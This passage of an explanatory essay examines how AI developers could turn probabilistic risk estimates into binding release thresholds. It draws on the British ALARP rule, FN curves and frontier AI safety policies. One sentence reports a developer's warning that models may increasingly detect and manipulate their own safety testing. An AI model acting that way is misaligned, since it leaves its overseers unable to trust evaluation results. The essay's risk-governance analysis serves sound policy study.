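# Turning Probabilistic Risk Estimates into Binding Safeguard Thresholds

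## From a risk estimate to a decision to release

A risk threshold is a numeric limit on the probability of a harm of stated severity over a stated period. Regulators in several dangerous industries set such limits. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a comparable decision each time they finish one, but they mostly base safeguards on tests of what the model can do rather than on risk thresholds. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who may use the model, or protection against theft of its weights (the trained numbers that make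 it work).

Suppose a company has just finished a model. The numbers in this example are illustrative. In a test, 40% of people without laboratory training used the model to write a workable plan for producing a dangerous pathogen, compared with 10% of a group that had only a search engine. The company's analysts estimate that releasing the model without safeguards would add 3 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. With filters and identity checks, they estimate it would add 3 in 100,000. The chief executive can release the model as it is, release it with these safeguards, or delay release while engineers build better ones.

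In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its misuse classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful requests) were not yet good enough for models that capable, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He gave the researchers six more weeks and left open a further delay in January. He did not cite a probability when explaining the decision.

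### What the estimate measures

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the probability means little without a stated time period. Aviation regulators express it per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but they point out that a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, which a one-year window would miss.

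Analysts often use a frequency, the average number of events per year, instead of a probability. For rare events, the frequency and the annual probability are nearly equal. If attacks occur at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one attack in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.0003 per year, that probability is 0.03% for one year and about 0.3% for ten. At a rate of 0.5 per year, the probability of at least one attack in a year is 39%, not 50%.

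Multiplying an event's yearly frequency by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths per year, which in the example is 0.0003 × 10,000 = 3. A faulty appliance that kills three people a year, one at a time, has the same expected deaths, but most people would not regard the two as the same problem. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies, and for societal risk, the chance of events that kill many people at once.

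For AI the difference is enormous. Three expected deaths spread over eight billion people come to about 4 in 10 billion per person per year, more than two thousand times below the limit of one in a million that many regulators use for individuals. Yet 3 in 10,000 is a high yearly chance for a disaster of this size. UK limits for the transport of dangerous substances treat 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000, a tenth as many. A company that borrowed only the individual limit would approve almost anything. (Regulators usually draw societal limits on a graph of frequency against deaths, the FN curve.)

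Risk can also be estimated before or after safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Oxford, calls the first inherent risk and the second residual risk. In the example, the added risk is 3 in 10,000 before safeguards and 3 in 100,000 after them, so the case for release depends entirely on the claim that the filters and identity checks stop nine-tenths of the extra attacks.

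The choice of baseline can change the answer just as much. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, and marginal risk is the amount it adds to some baseline. Suppose attackers using a model without safeguards would have a 4 in 10,000 chance of success per year. Some of them would have succeeded with textbooks and a search engine, so the model adds 3 in 10,000 to that baseline. If rival models already on sale offer nearly the same help, it adds perhaps 0.5 in 10,000. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model would pass without safeguards only if the baseline included those rival models.

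Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers measure marginal risk against many different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which small increases add up. If the limit is an increase of 1 in 10,000, ten releases that each add 0.5 in 10,000 to the one before would all pass, but together they would add five times the limit. Koessler and colleagues still think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as analysts state the increase in percentage points, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

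The estimate is also uncertain, for two unrelated reasons. Even if everyone knew the rate of attacks exactly, nobody could say whether one would happen next year. That is chance variation, and no research removes it. But the analysts do not know the rate either. Their best guess with safeguards is 3 in 100,000, and they would not be astonished by 3 in a million or by 3 in 10,000. This is lack of knowledge, which better tests and better data can reduce. (Statisticians call chance variation aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.)

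Lack of knowledge causes most of the problems described below. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the best guess is within the limit, but the top of the range exceeds it. Errors from lack of knowledge also don't average out as luck does, because analysts who misjudge the filters misjudge every model that relies on them. The range is wide for AI because there are few past incidents to count, so analysts depend on modelling and expert judgement. A single score can hide this uncertainty and give what Ziosi and colleagues call a false sense of precision.

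### Five steps from a limit to a consequence

Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator should ideally choose the limit, because the harm falls largely on people outside the company. Aviation regulators already set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but in AI the choice has mostly fallen to company executives. Whoever chooses must also decide which harms the limit covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone who compared just the 30 and the 100 would think the rule had become about three times laxer. A reviewer should ask whether the limit was written down before the estimate was known, since a company with a product to sell has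 a strong incentive to find its estimate acceptable.

Analysts inside the company estimate the risk, ideally with outside experts. They build a risk model, a chain of steps from the AI model's capabilities to a harm, with a probability or rate at each step. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total. The evidence is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who wants to attack and with what means. A reviewer needs to know which step affects the total most and what evidence supports its number.

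Testing teams cannot measure a probability of mass death directly, so test designers and safeguard engineers have to translate the limit into terms they can use. They work back through the risk model to the ability at which risk would pass the limit, then to a test result that would reveal that ability, and then to safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use overall safety goals to judge whether plants need a new requirement. The reviewer should ask whether an AI model that falls just short of the test result could still exceed the limit. The model may improve after the tests, testers may miss some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for this reason. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

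The next step is the release rule, which states how an uncertain estimate and a limit lead to a decision of go, go with safeguards, or no-go. Under the standard rule, if the estimate exceeds the limit, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again, and does not release the model until the estimate is within the limit. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and a separate body of trustees must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. A reviewer needs to know whether the decision-makers compared the limit with the best guess, the average or the pessimistic end of the range, because in the example above that choice alone determines whether the model with safeguards is released.

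Last, a threshold is binding only when someone other than the person who wants to proceed can enforce the consequence of crossing it, such as a regulator who can refuse permission or a board with a veto. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. These are very different conditions, and a reviewer can tell which one applies by asking who could stop the release if the chief executive wanted it to go ahead.

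### Thresholds, triggers and commitments

People use the word "threshold" for several parts of this process, which makes policies look more complete than they are. Four parts need separate names. An invented policy for the model above might contain all of them:

- A risk threshold: release may add no more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people.
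- A capability threshold, which is a described ability that calls for stated safeguards or for holding the model back: the model gives people without laboratory training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
- A trigger, the test result or other observation that counts as reaching a threshold: 30% of untrained participants write a workable plan.
- A commitment to act: once the trigger fires, the company will not release the model until safeguards bring the added risk below the limit.

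If the last line were replaced with "the company will review its safeguards and take appropriate measures", the policy would still contain the limit, the described ability and the test. The model scored 40%, well past the trigger, and the analysts estimated the added risk without safeguards at three times the limit. Yet the executives could hold their review and release the model without safeguards the same day, and still comply with the policy's wording.

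Real policies rarely separate the parts neatly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This definition is only half of a risk threshold because it gives a severity but no probability. The same framework also has triggers based on test performance, which it calls "indicative thresholds."

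Anthropic's current policy partly matches the invented one. It has no numeric limit on probability and does not fix its tests in advance, but it does have capability thresholds, each with the safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Earlier versions of the policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the current version keeps the thresholds in revised form but drops the pause commitment.

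Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. It also promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The delay of November 2026 suggests that it takes this seriously, but an outsider could not have predicted the delay from the policy or insisted on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the general point that thresholds have meaning only when they connect to actual policy and procedural decisions.

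### Closeness to harm against ease of checking

Koessler and colleagues compare three possible bases for a threshold: the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the risk it poses. Training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. (The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10^25 operations to pick out models for closer scrutiny.) Risk is closest to what people care about but hardest to measure, and capabilities fall in between on both counts. The main dispute about AI thresholds is whether capabilities or risk should decide a release.

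One argument for a numeric risk limit is that it accounts for who can use a model and how well society is defended, as well as what the model can do. A model with an alarming test score may pose little risk if the people who would misuse it cannot get access, or if society has good defences. Risk can also be high when a modest capability reaches a very large number of ill-intentioned users. Another argument is that a risk limit puts different dangers into the same units, so that a company does not spend heavily on preventing one death from cyberattacks while neglecting ten from pathogens. A risk limit also leaves engineers free to find the cheapest safeguard that works.

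However, a limit is only as good as the estimate that staff compare with it. If an estimate ranges from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, staff cannot tell whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and a motivated analyst can easily choose a figure that gives the preferred answer. Outsiders can rerun a capability test much more easily than they can audit a guess about terrorists' intentions. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an expert meeting where some participants stressed that thresholds are useful when someone can assess a system against them, and that AI's risks are hard to estimate because it is new and general-purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

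The case for basing release decisions on capability thresholds depends on whether estimating risk directly introduces more error than using capability as a proxy for it. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged that it does. They recommended that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. That still seems the most defensible position, but the advantage of capability thresholds is smaller than it looks, because whoever decides that a certain ability is too dangerous has already made a rough risk estimate without writing it down. Capability tests are also becoming less reliable. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often, and it now warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

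The compromise also depends on companies deriving their capability thresholds from a limit. As of April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that most still used capability as a substitute for risk. A capability measure shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out the outside conditions that determine how likely it is.

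## Limits on the risk to one person and the ALARP rule

A company needs a risk limit before it can derive capability thresholds from one, and older industries have decades of experience in setting such limits. The British scheme is the most fully explained. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power people should tolerate. Many experts at the time thought the public could not understand such numbers and did not want them. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) set out the scheme, and *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it beyond nuclear power. HSE still publishes the 2001 document to show how its inspectors evaluate risks.

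### Three bands

HSE sorts risks into three bands. The top band contains intolerable risks, and the regulator would rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless the operator could reduce the risk or there were exceptional reasons to continue, such as an emergency crew saving lives. The bottom band contains broadly acceptable risks, which are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. The middle band contains risks that people tolerate for the sake of jobs, electricity or some other benefit. The operator must assess such a risk properly, reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and keep checking whether new knowledge or technology allows a further cut.

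HSE says people "tolerate" a risk when they expect somebody to keep working on it, and "accept" a risk when they are content to leave it alone. An operator below the upper limit must therefore still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. This legal duty applies even in the bottom band, although inspectors rarely ask for more there. By contrast, the standard release rule for AI models described earlier lets a developer stop adding safeguards as soon as its estimate falls within the limit.

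### Where the yearly limits came from

HSE puts a number on each boundary, stated as individual risk (one person's yearly chance of death).

HSE set the upper limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because that was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. The riskier jobs in offshore oil, coal mining and roofing came close to it. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more.

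For the public, the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, because HSE judged that people living near a hazardous plant should face at most a tenth of the maximum risk for workers. It noted that this happened to match the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point, proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it considered that figure broadly achievable and measurable.

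The upper limit of the broadly acceptable band is a 1 in a million chance of death per year, for both workers and the public. HSE compared this with the chance of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises that chance by one part in 10,000. It is also roughly the yearly chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk people accept when they use electricity.

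All these limits depend on whose risk the analyst calculates. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether the company counts temporary staff and people who never go near radiation. HSE instead assesses a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always in the house nearest the site. This also prevents an employer from lowering the calculated risk by regularly dismissing and replacing workers so that none of them is exposed for long. Averaging an AI model's risk over the world's population dilutes it in the same way as counting workers who never go near radiation.

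In practice, few operators come near the upper limits, and most of the pressure on them comes from the ALARP duty. HSE reported that in 1999/2000 the yearly chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE may also act when a risk is below the lower boundary. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is in the broadly acceptable range, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants in danger. It says that the limits "rarely bite" and describes them as guidelines to be used with common sense.

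### Edwards and gross disproportion

The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. The court had to decide whether it would have been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides secure. Lord Justice Asquith, whom HSE quotes in its guidance to inspectors, held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner can leave the measure out only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

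The ALARP rule differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis in two ways. A measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth, as long as it does not cost grossly more. The owner also has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and cannot do so if nobody can say what the measure would cost or achieve.

To apply the test numerically, an analyst divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent. If the ratio is above a chosen multiplier, which HSE calls the disproportion factor, the operator may refuse the measure. No court has fixed the multiplier, and in 1992 HSE wrote that neither the regulator nor the companies wanted a fixed one, since both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. But inspectors do have rules of thumb. HSE reports that its nuclear division starts from figures HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers,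 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

The calculation also needs a value for preventing a death. This is the sum of what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to cut the chance of death by 1 in 100,000, preventing one death among 100,000 people is worth £1 million. HSE used roughly that figure in 2001 and doubled it for deaths from cancer. By 2003 the value was £1,336,800, according to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. Officials raise the value as incomes grow, so a real assessment should take the current figure from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. The £2 million in the examples below is an illustrative round number.

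In HSE's own worked example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts estimated its probability at 1 in 100,000 per year. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth £9,283. With a multiplier of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000, or less than £4,000 a year. The sum is small because the explosion is so unlikely, and an error in the estimated probability would change it proportionally.

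When a company weighs the cost of a safety measure against the reduction in risk, it may count installation, maintenance and lost production. If it will make the same sales later, it may count only the interest lost by waiting for them, not the sales themselves. It must subtract any savings from the total. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, because HSE wants rich and poor operators to meet the same standard. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper and reduces risk nearly as much.

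Inspectors seldom need this arithmetic. HSE usually compares what an operator does with established good practice, such as an approved code or an engineering standard, assuming that whoever wrote it already weighed the costs against the risks. An operator cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

Companies that have to make the calculation still do it unevenly after more than 75 years. In 2025, Britain's rail regulator found that companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that over the following year Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, introduced a standard cost-benefit tool and used it on three recommendations from accident investigators. It decided against altering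 existing equipment that stops trains at red signals, which investigators had asked it to reconsider after a collision near Salisbury. But it went ahead with better control of trees and other vegetation after a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee.

### How the duty depends on the estimate

Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The chance falls by 0.0008, which prevents an expected 0.8 deaths a year. At £2 million a life, that is worth £1.6 million a year. With a multiplier of 10, the operator must install the safeguard unless it costs more than £16 million a year.

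Suppose the analysts had put both probabilities 100 times lower, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500,000. The same safeguard would then save only 0.008 expected deaths a year, and the operator would have to spend at most £160,000. The operator might also argue that a low risk deserves a multiplier of 2, which would reduce the ceiling to £32,000. It would probably lose that argument, since HSE used 10 for the chemical plant because an explosion there, though just as unlikely, would have such severe consequences.

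The estimate also determines which band the risk falls in. HSE treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. On the first set of numbers, the operator would therefore have to reduce the risk whatever the cost, even if that meant spending more than the £16 million ceiling. An analyst who lowered the estimate by a factor of 100, as in the second set, could replace that duty with one that takes cost into account and has a ceiling of £160,000.

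HSE guards against this mainly by putting the burden of proof on the operator. An operator that rejects a measure usually has to show how its result depends on its assumptions. According to HSE, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that factor, the result is not a compelling reason to leave the measure out, unless the operator has already used the most pessimistic value. Uncertainty therefore tends to increase what the operator must spend. This helps only if the operator states the uncertainty honestly, and even an honest analyst who is wrong by a factor of 100 may well believe the error is at most a factor of 3.

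### What the numbers in other industries limit

Regulators in other industries also publish very small probabilities, and people often quote them side by side as if they measured the same thing. They don't:

| Rule | Figure | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of one worker because of the job |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of one person near a large plant |
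| British broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million per year | Death of one worker or member of the public |
| US nuclear goal for sudden deaths | About 1 in 2 million per year | Death in a reactor accident of an average person living within a mile |
| US nuclear goal for cancer | About 2 in 1 million per year | Fatal cancer, caused by the plant, in an average person living within ten miles |
| US core-damage figure | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe damage to one reactor's fuel, even if nobody is hurt |
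| US large-release figure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | A large escape of radioactive material before people nearby can leave |
| Aviation figure | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | One type of catastrophic failure on one aircraft |
| French GAMAB rule | No fixed number | Total risk of a new transport system, compared with an existing one |

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and fatal cancer. The first two US figures in the table follow from that. Calculating whether a plant meets them requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and medical effects, so engineers mostly use the core-damage and large-release figures, which require fewer assumptions. The two sets of figures are reasonably consistent. For example, if a large early release has a yearly chance of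 1 in 100,000 and kills one in twenty of the people within a mile, each person there has a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of dying from one, which equals the goal for accidental death. Operating experience has not always confirmed the calculated frequencies. The regulator uses the goals to judge its own rules, and a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence.

Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from system failures, or about one per 10 million flight-hours for all systems together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible types of failure that could destroy it and divided this total equally among them. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to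 the whole aircraft.

A limit per hour or per use also permits more accidents as use increases. For example, an AI developer could promise that no more than one conversation in a billion would give an attacker decisive help. If people had a billion conversations a day with the model, this limit would allow one such case every day, even though it sounds as strict as the aviation rule.

The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), requires a new railway or metro system to be at least as safe as a comparable system already in service, so no one has to decide how much risk is too much. Designers may accept more risk in one part of the system if they reduce it elsewhere. The rule works well for railways because there are good records of past accidents and new trains usually replace old ones.

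GAMAB looks attractive for AI because it needs no agreement on an absolute limit and resembles the practice of measuring marginal risk against rival models. But new AI models are usually used alongside existing ones, so here too the risks can add up. There is also no accident record from which to calculate the risk from existing models. If that risk were already too high, an equally dangerous new model would still pass.

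### What ALARP would need for AI

ALARP depends on good practice that both inspectors and companies recognise, and AI has little of it. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, and most AI risk standards date from when AI systems were narrower. Developers share some practices, such as filtering dangerous requests and protecting model weights, but HSE warns its inspectors that a practice may fall short of what the law requires even if the whole industry follows it.

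Where no good practice exists for controlling a hazard, HSE looks at other available controls. If it trusts none of them to work, it treats the risk as intolerable and considers a ban. One of the rare examples is 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical that turns to vapour so easily that exposure is very hard to control. When the likelihood of a harm is highly uncertain, HSE gives more weight to the consequences, and in the extreme case it assumes that the harm will happen. Capability thresholds also set likelihood aside, so their logic is much like this part of traditional safety regulation.

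The test also needs a list of possible safeguards, with the cost of each and how much it would reduce the risk. An AI developer can work out what a filter costs to run. It is harder to estimate the cost of blocking biologists' legitimate questions, and harder still to estimate what fraction of attacks the filter would stop, because there are so few attacks to learn from. A chemical engineer can often look up how frequently a type of valve fails, but a filter's past failure rate may not predict its future one, because attackers keep looking for new ways around it.

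Finally, whoever creates the risk must be required to prove to someone else that they have done enough to reduce it. Operators of some major hazards in Britain submit a written safety case, which HSE can reject, and the courts make the final decision. In most countries, AI developers have no comparable burden, and their own executives usually decide whether they have done enough. They also argue that if they hold back, customers will turn to a less careful rival, an excuse that ALARP would probably not allow. HSE considers a similar case, in which a railway raises its fares and some passengers switch to cars, which are more dangerous. It concludes that the railway need not take this into account, because it controls only its own fares and cannot work out the overall effect. The government can consider such effects. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would be responsible for the risk from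 its own model, whatever its rivals might do, and would leave those rivals to a regulator.

Even without these conditions, ALARP adds a duty to keep reducing risk after the limit has been met. In the invented example from earlier, the model's safeguards reduce the added yearly probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people to 3 in 100,000. This is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, so a limit alone would require nothing more of the developer. If a better filter would halve the remaining risk, it would save 0.15 expected deaths a year. With the same £2 million per death prevented and multiplier of 10, ALARP would require the developer to pay up to £3 million a year for the filter.

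The analysts' estimates ranged from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, so the ceiling could be anywhere from £300,000 to £30 million. That range is far too wide to settle a close case, but a filter that costs £200,000 is compulsory even on the most optimistic estimate. If the developer also had the burden of proof, it would struggle to reject a £20 million filter, because the cost would not be grossly disproportionate on the most pessimistic estimate. ALARP would be most useful for AI when safeguards are cheap, and regulators could require those safeguards well before anyone can estimate the risk accurately.

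ALARP is a much weaker reason to delay a release. Suppose the filters for the same model will take six more weeks to finish, and the developer wants to release it now. On the analysts' best guesses, six weeks without the filters would add about 0.3 expected deaths, or roughly £6 million after the multiplier. HSE's rules would stop the developer from counting sales that it will make later, but customers who leave for a rival are a real loss, and for a large company that loss could easily exceed £6 million. The ALARP calculation would then permit the release, but the upper limit would still forbid it, because without the filters the model adds a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, three times the limit.

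## Limits on accidents that kill many people: FN curves

The limit that would forbid that release covers one outcome, an attack that kills 10,000 people. Most hazards have many possible outcomes. A leak at a chemical plant might kill two workers or, if the wind blows towards a town, several hundred residents. Regulators who want a limit for every size of accident use an FN curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. A criterion line on the same graph shows the highest frequency they allow at each N.

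### Building a curve

Analysts list the accidents that could happen and estimate a frequency and a number of deaths for each. They sort the list from most deaths to fewest, then add up the frequencies as they go down it. The numbers for this chemical site are illustrative:

| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud reaches the town | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
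| Toxic cloud reaches nearby offices | 60 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| Explosion | 15 | 0.0002 | 0.00026 |
| Fire | 2 | 0.001 | 0.00126 |

The figure of 0.00026 for the explosion includes both toxic clouds, because an accident that kills 400 people also kills at least 15. The analysts plot the last column against the number of deaths on logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten. The curve is a staircase that descends to the right. It stays at 0.00126 up to 2 deaths, then at 0.00026 up to 15, and ends at 400. The curve's heights at every whole number from 1 to 400 add up to the site's expected deaths, 0.012 per year.

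Many organisations use a simpler tool called a risk matrix, which sorts events into a grid by likelihood and severity. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, points out that a matrix generally ignores the combined effect of several events. An analyst could therefore split one scenario into ten less likely ones and move each into a lower-risk box, but this would not change the FN curve.

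When accidents are common enough, analysts can base FN curves on recorded accidents. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does this for fatal rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. An FN curve for catastrophic misuse of AI would have to be based entirely on forecasts.

### The slope of the criterion line

Most criterion lines have the form F(N) = C / N^a. The constant C is the allowed yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent a sets the slope. If a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Both lines are straight on logarithmic axes, and the line for a = 2 falls twice as steeply.

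The slopes in use typically lie between 1 and 2, according to *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety. The usual argument for a steep line is that an explosion that kills 1,000 people can stop a community from functioning, while 1,000 separate road deaths do not. Some psychologists object that the number of deaths is too crude a measure of the harm an accident does to society. A criterion can also have a horizontal cut-off, which caps the frequency of fatal accidents of any size, or a vertical cut-off, which forbids accidents above a certain size, however unlikely.

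The Dutch line for hazardous industrial sites is 0.001 / N², with no cut-offs. HSE gives only one point, the limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. To turn this point into a line, someone has to choose a slope. With a slope of 1, C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01.

The illustrative site passes the British test. Accidents that kill 60 or more people have a frequency of about 1 in 17,000, which is below the slope-1 line's limit of 1 in 6,000. But the site exceeds the Dutch line at every step of the curve, by a factor of 1,600 at 400 deaths.

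### Where the two limits came from

Limits that tighten as accidents get larger came from nuclear engineering. In the late 1960s F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, proposed a limit line on a graph for reactor accidents. The more radioactive iodine an accident would release, the more rarely it was allowed to happen. Later FN criteria measured accidents by deaths instead of iodine released.

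The British point comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* recounts that two oil companies had permission to build refineries there, and that a proposal to withdraw permission for one of them led to an investigation. According to Holden's *Developments in Risk Assessment and Its Applications in Process Plant Safety Studies*, the technical assessor at a public inquiry wanted the risk estimated before anyone decided whether it was justified. HSE published the estimate in 1978, and a Dutch pilot study of similar plants soon followed. After operators made safety improvements at Canvey, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

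The British limit therefore records what ministers accepted in one place. They were considering a cluster of installations, but HSE applies the limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, a pipeline or a railway line. Officials have also read the Canvey result differently. The advisory committee that used it for the transport of dangerous goods attached the frequency of 1 in 5,000 to 500 deaths, not 50, so the transport limit of 1 in 10,000 for an accident that kills 1,000 people is ten times more lenient than a slope-1 line through HSE's point.

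### Extending the lines to a million deaths

Neither country designed its limit for disasters on the scale that worries AI developers, but the formulas give an answer for any number of deaths:

| Deaths | Slope-1 line through the British point | Dutch line | British limit divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
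| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million (10^−8) | 1 in 1 million billion (10^−15) | 10 million |

Nobody could verify that an activity meets either limit for accidents that kill a million or more people. The British line permits one such accident every 100 million years. If analysts have only an accident-free record to go on, they need one about three times that long, or 300 million years, to be 95% confident that the activity meets the limit. The Dutch line permits one such accident in a period about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

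Analysts could instead calculate the probability from a risk model, but then the chance that the model is wrong matters more than the number it produces. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked a route to disaster with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the yearly probability of disaster, which is ten times the British limit and 100 million times the Dutch one.

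The two lines differ by a factor of ten times the number of deaths. At a million deaths, the different values of C account for a factor of ten and the slopes for a factor of a million. Officials chose those slopes with chemical accidents in mind, where the gap matters much less, so anyone who applies either line to AI lets a judgement about chemical plants determine almost the whole answer. Even the Netherlands does not use one slope for everything. Its industrial line gives extra weight to large accidents, but Jongejan found that the cost-benefit studies for its flood defences count every death equally. HSE warns that its criteria may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush, and an engineered epidemic is even less like a chemical leak than those are.

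With safeguards, the AI model in the running example adds a risk of 3 in 100,000 per year. That is within the company's invented limit, but it is 30 times the British line for 10,000 deaths and 3 million times the Dutch one. Even the most optimistic estimate, 3 in a million, is above both. If the company adopted either line, it would have to keep the model off the market. If it rejected both, it would need to explain why it tolerates far more risk than a chemical plant may create.

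### Evans and Verlander's objection

Criterion lines also have a logical flaw. Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments.

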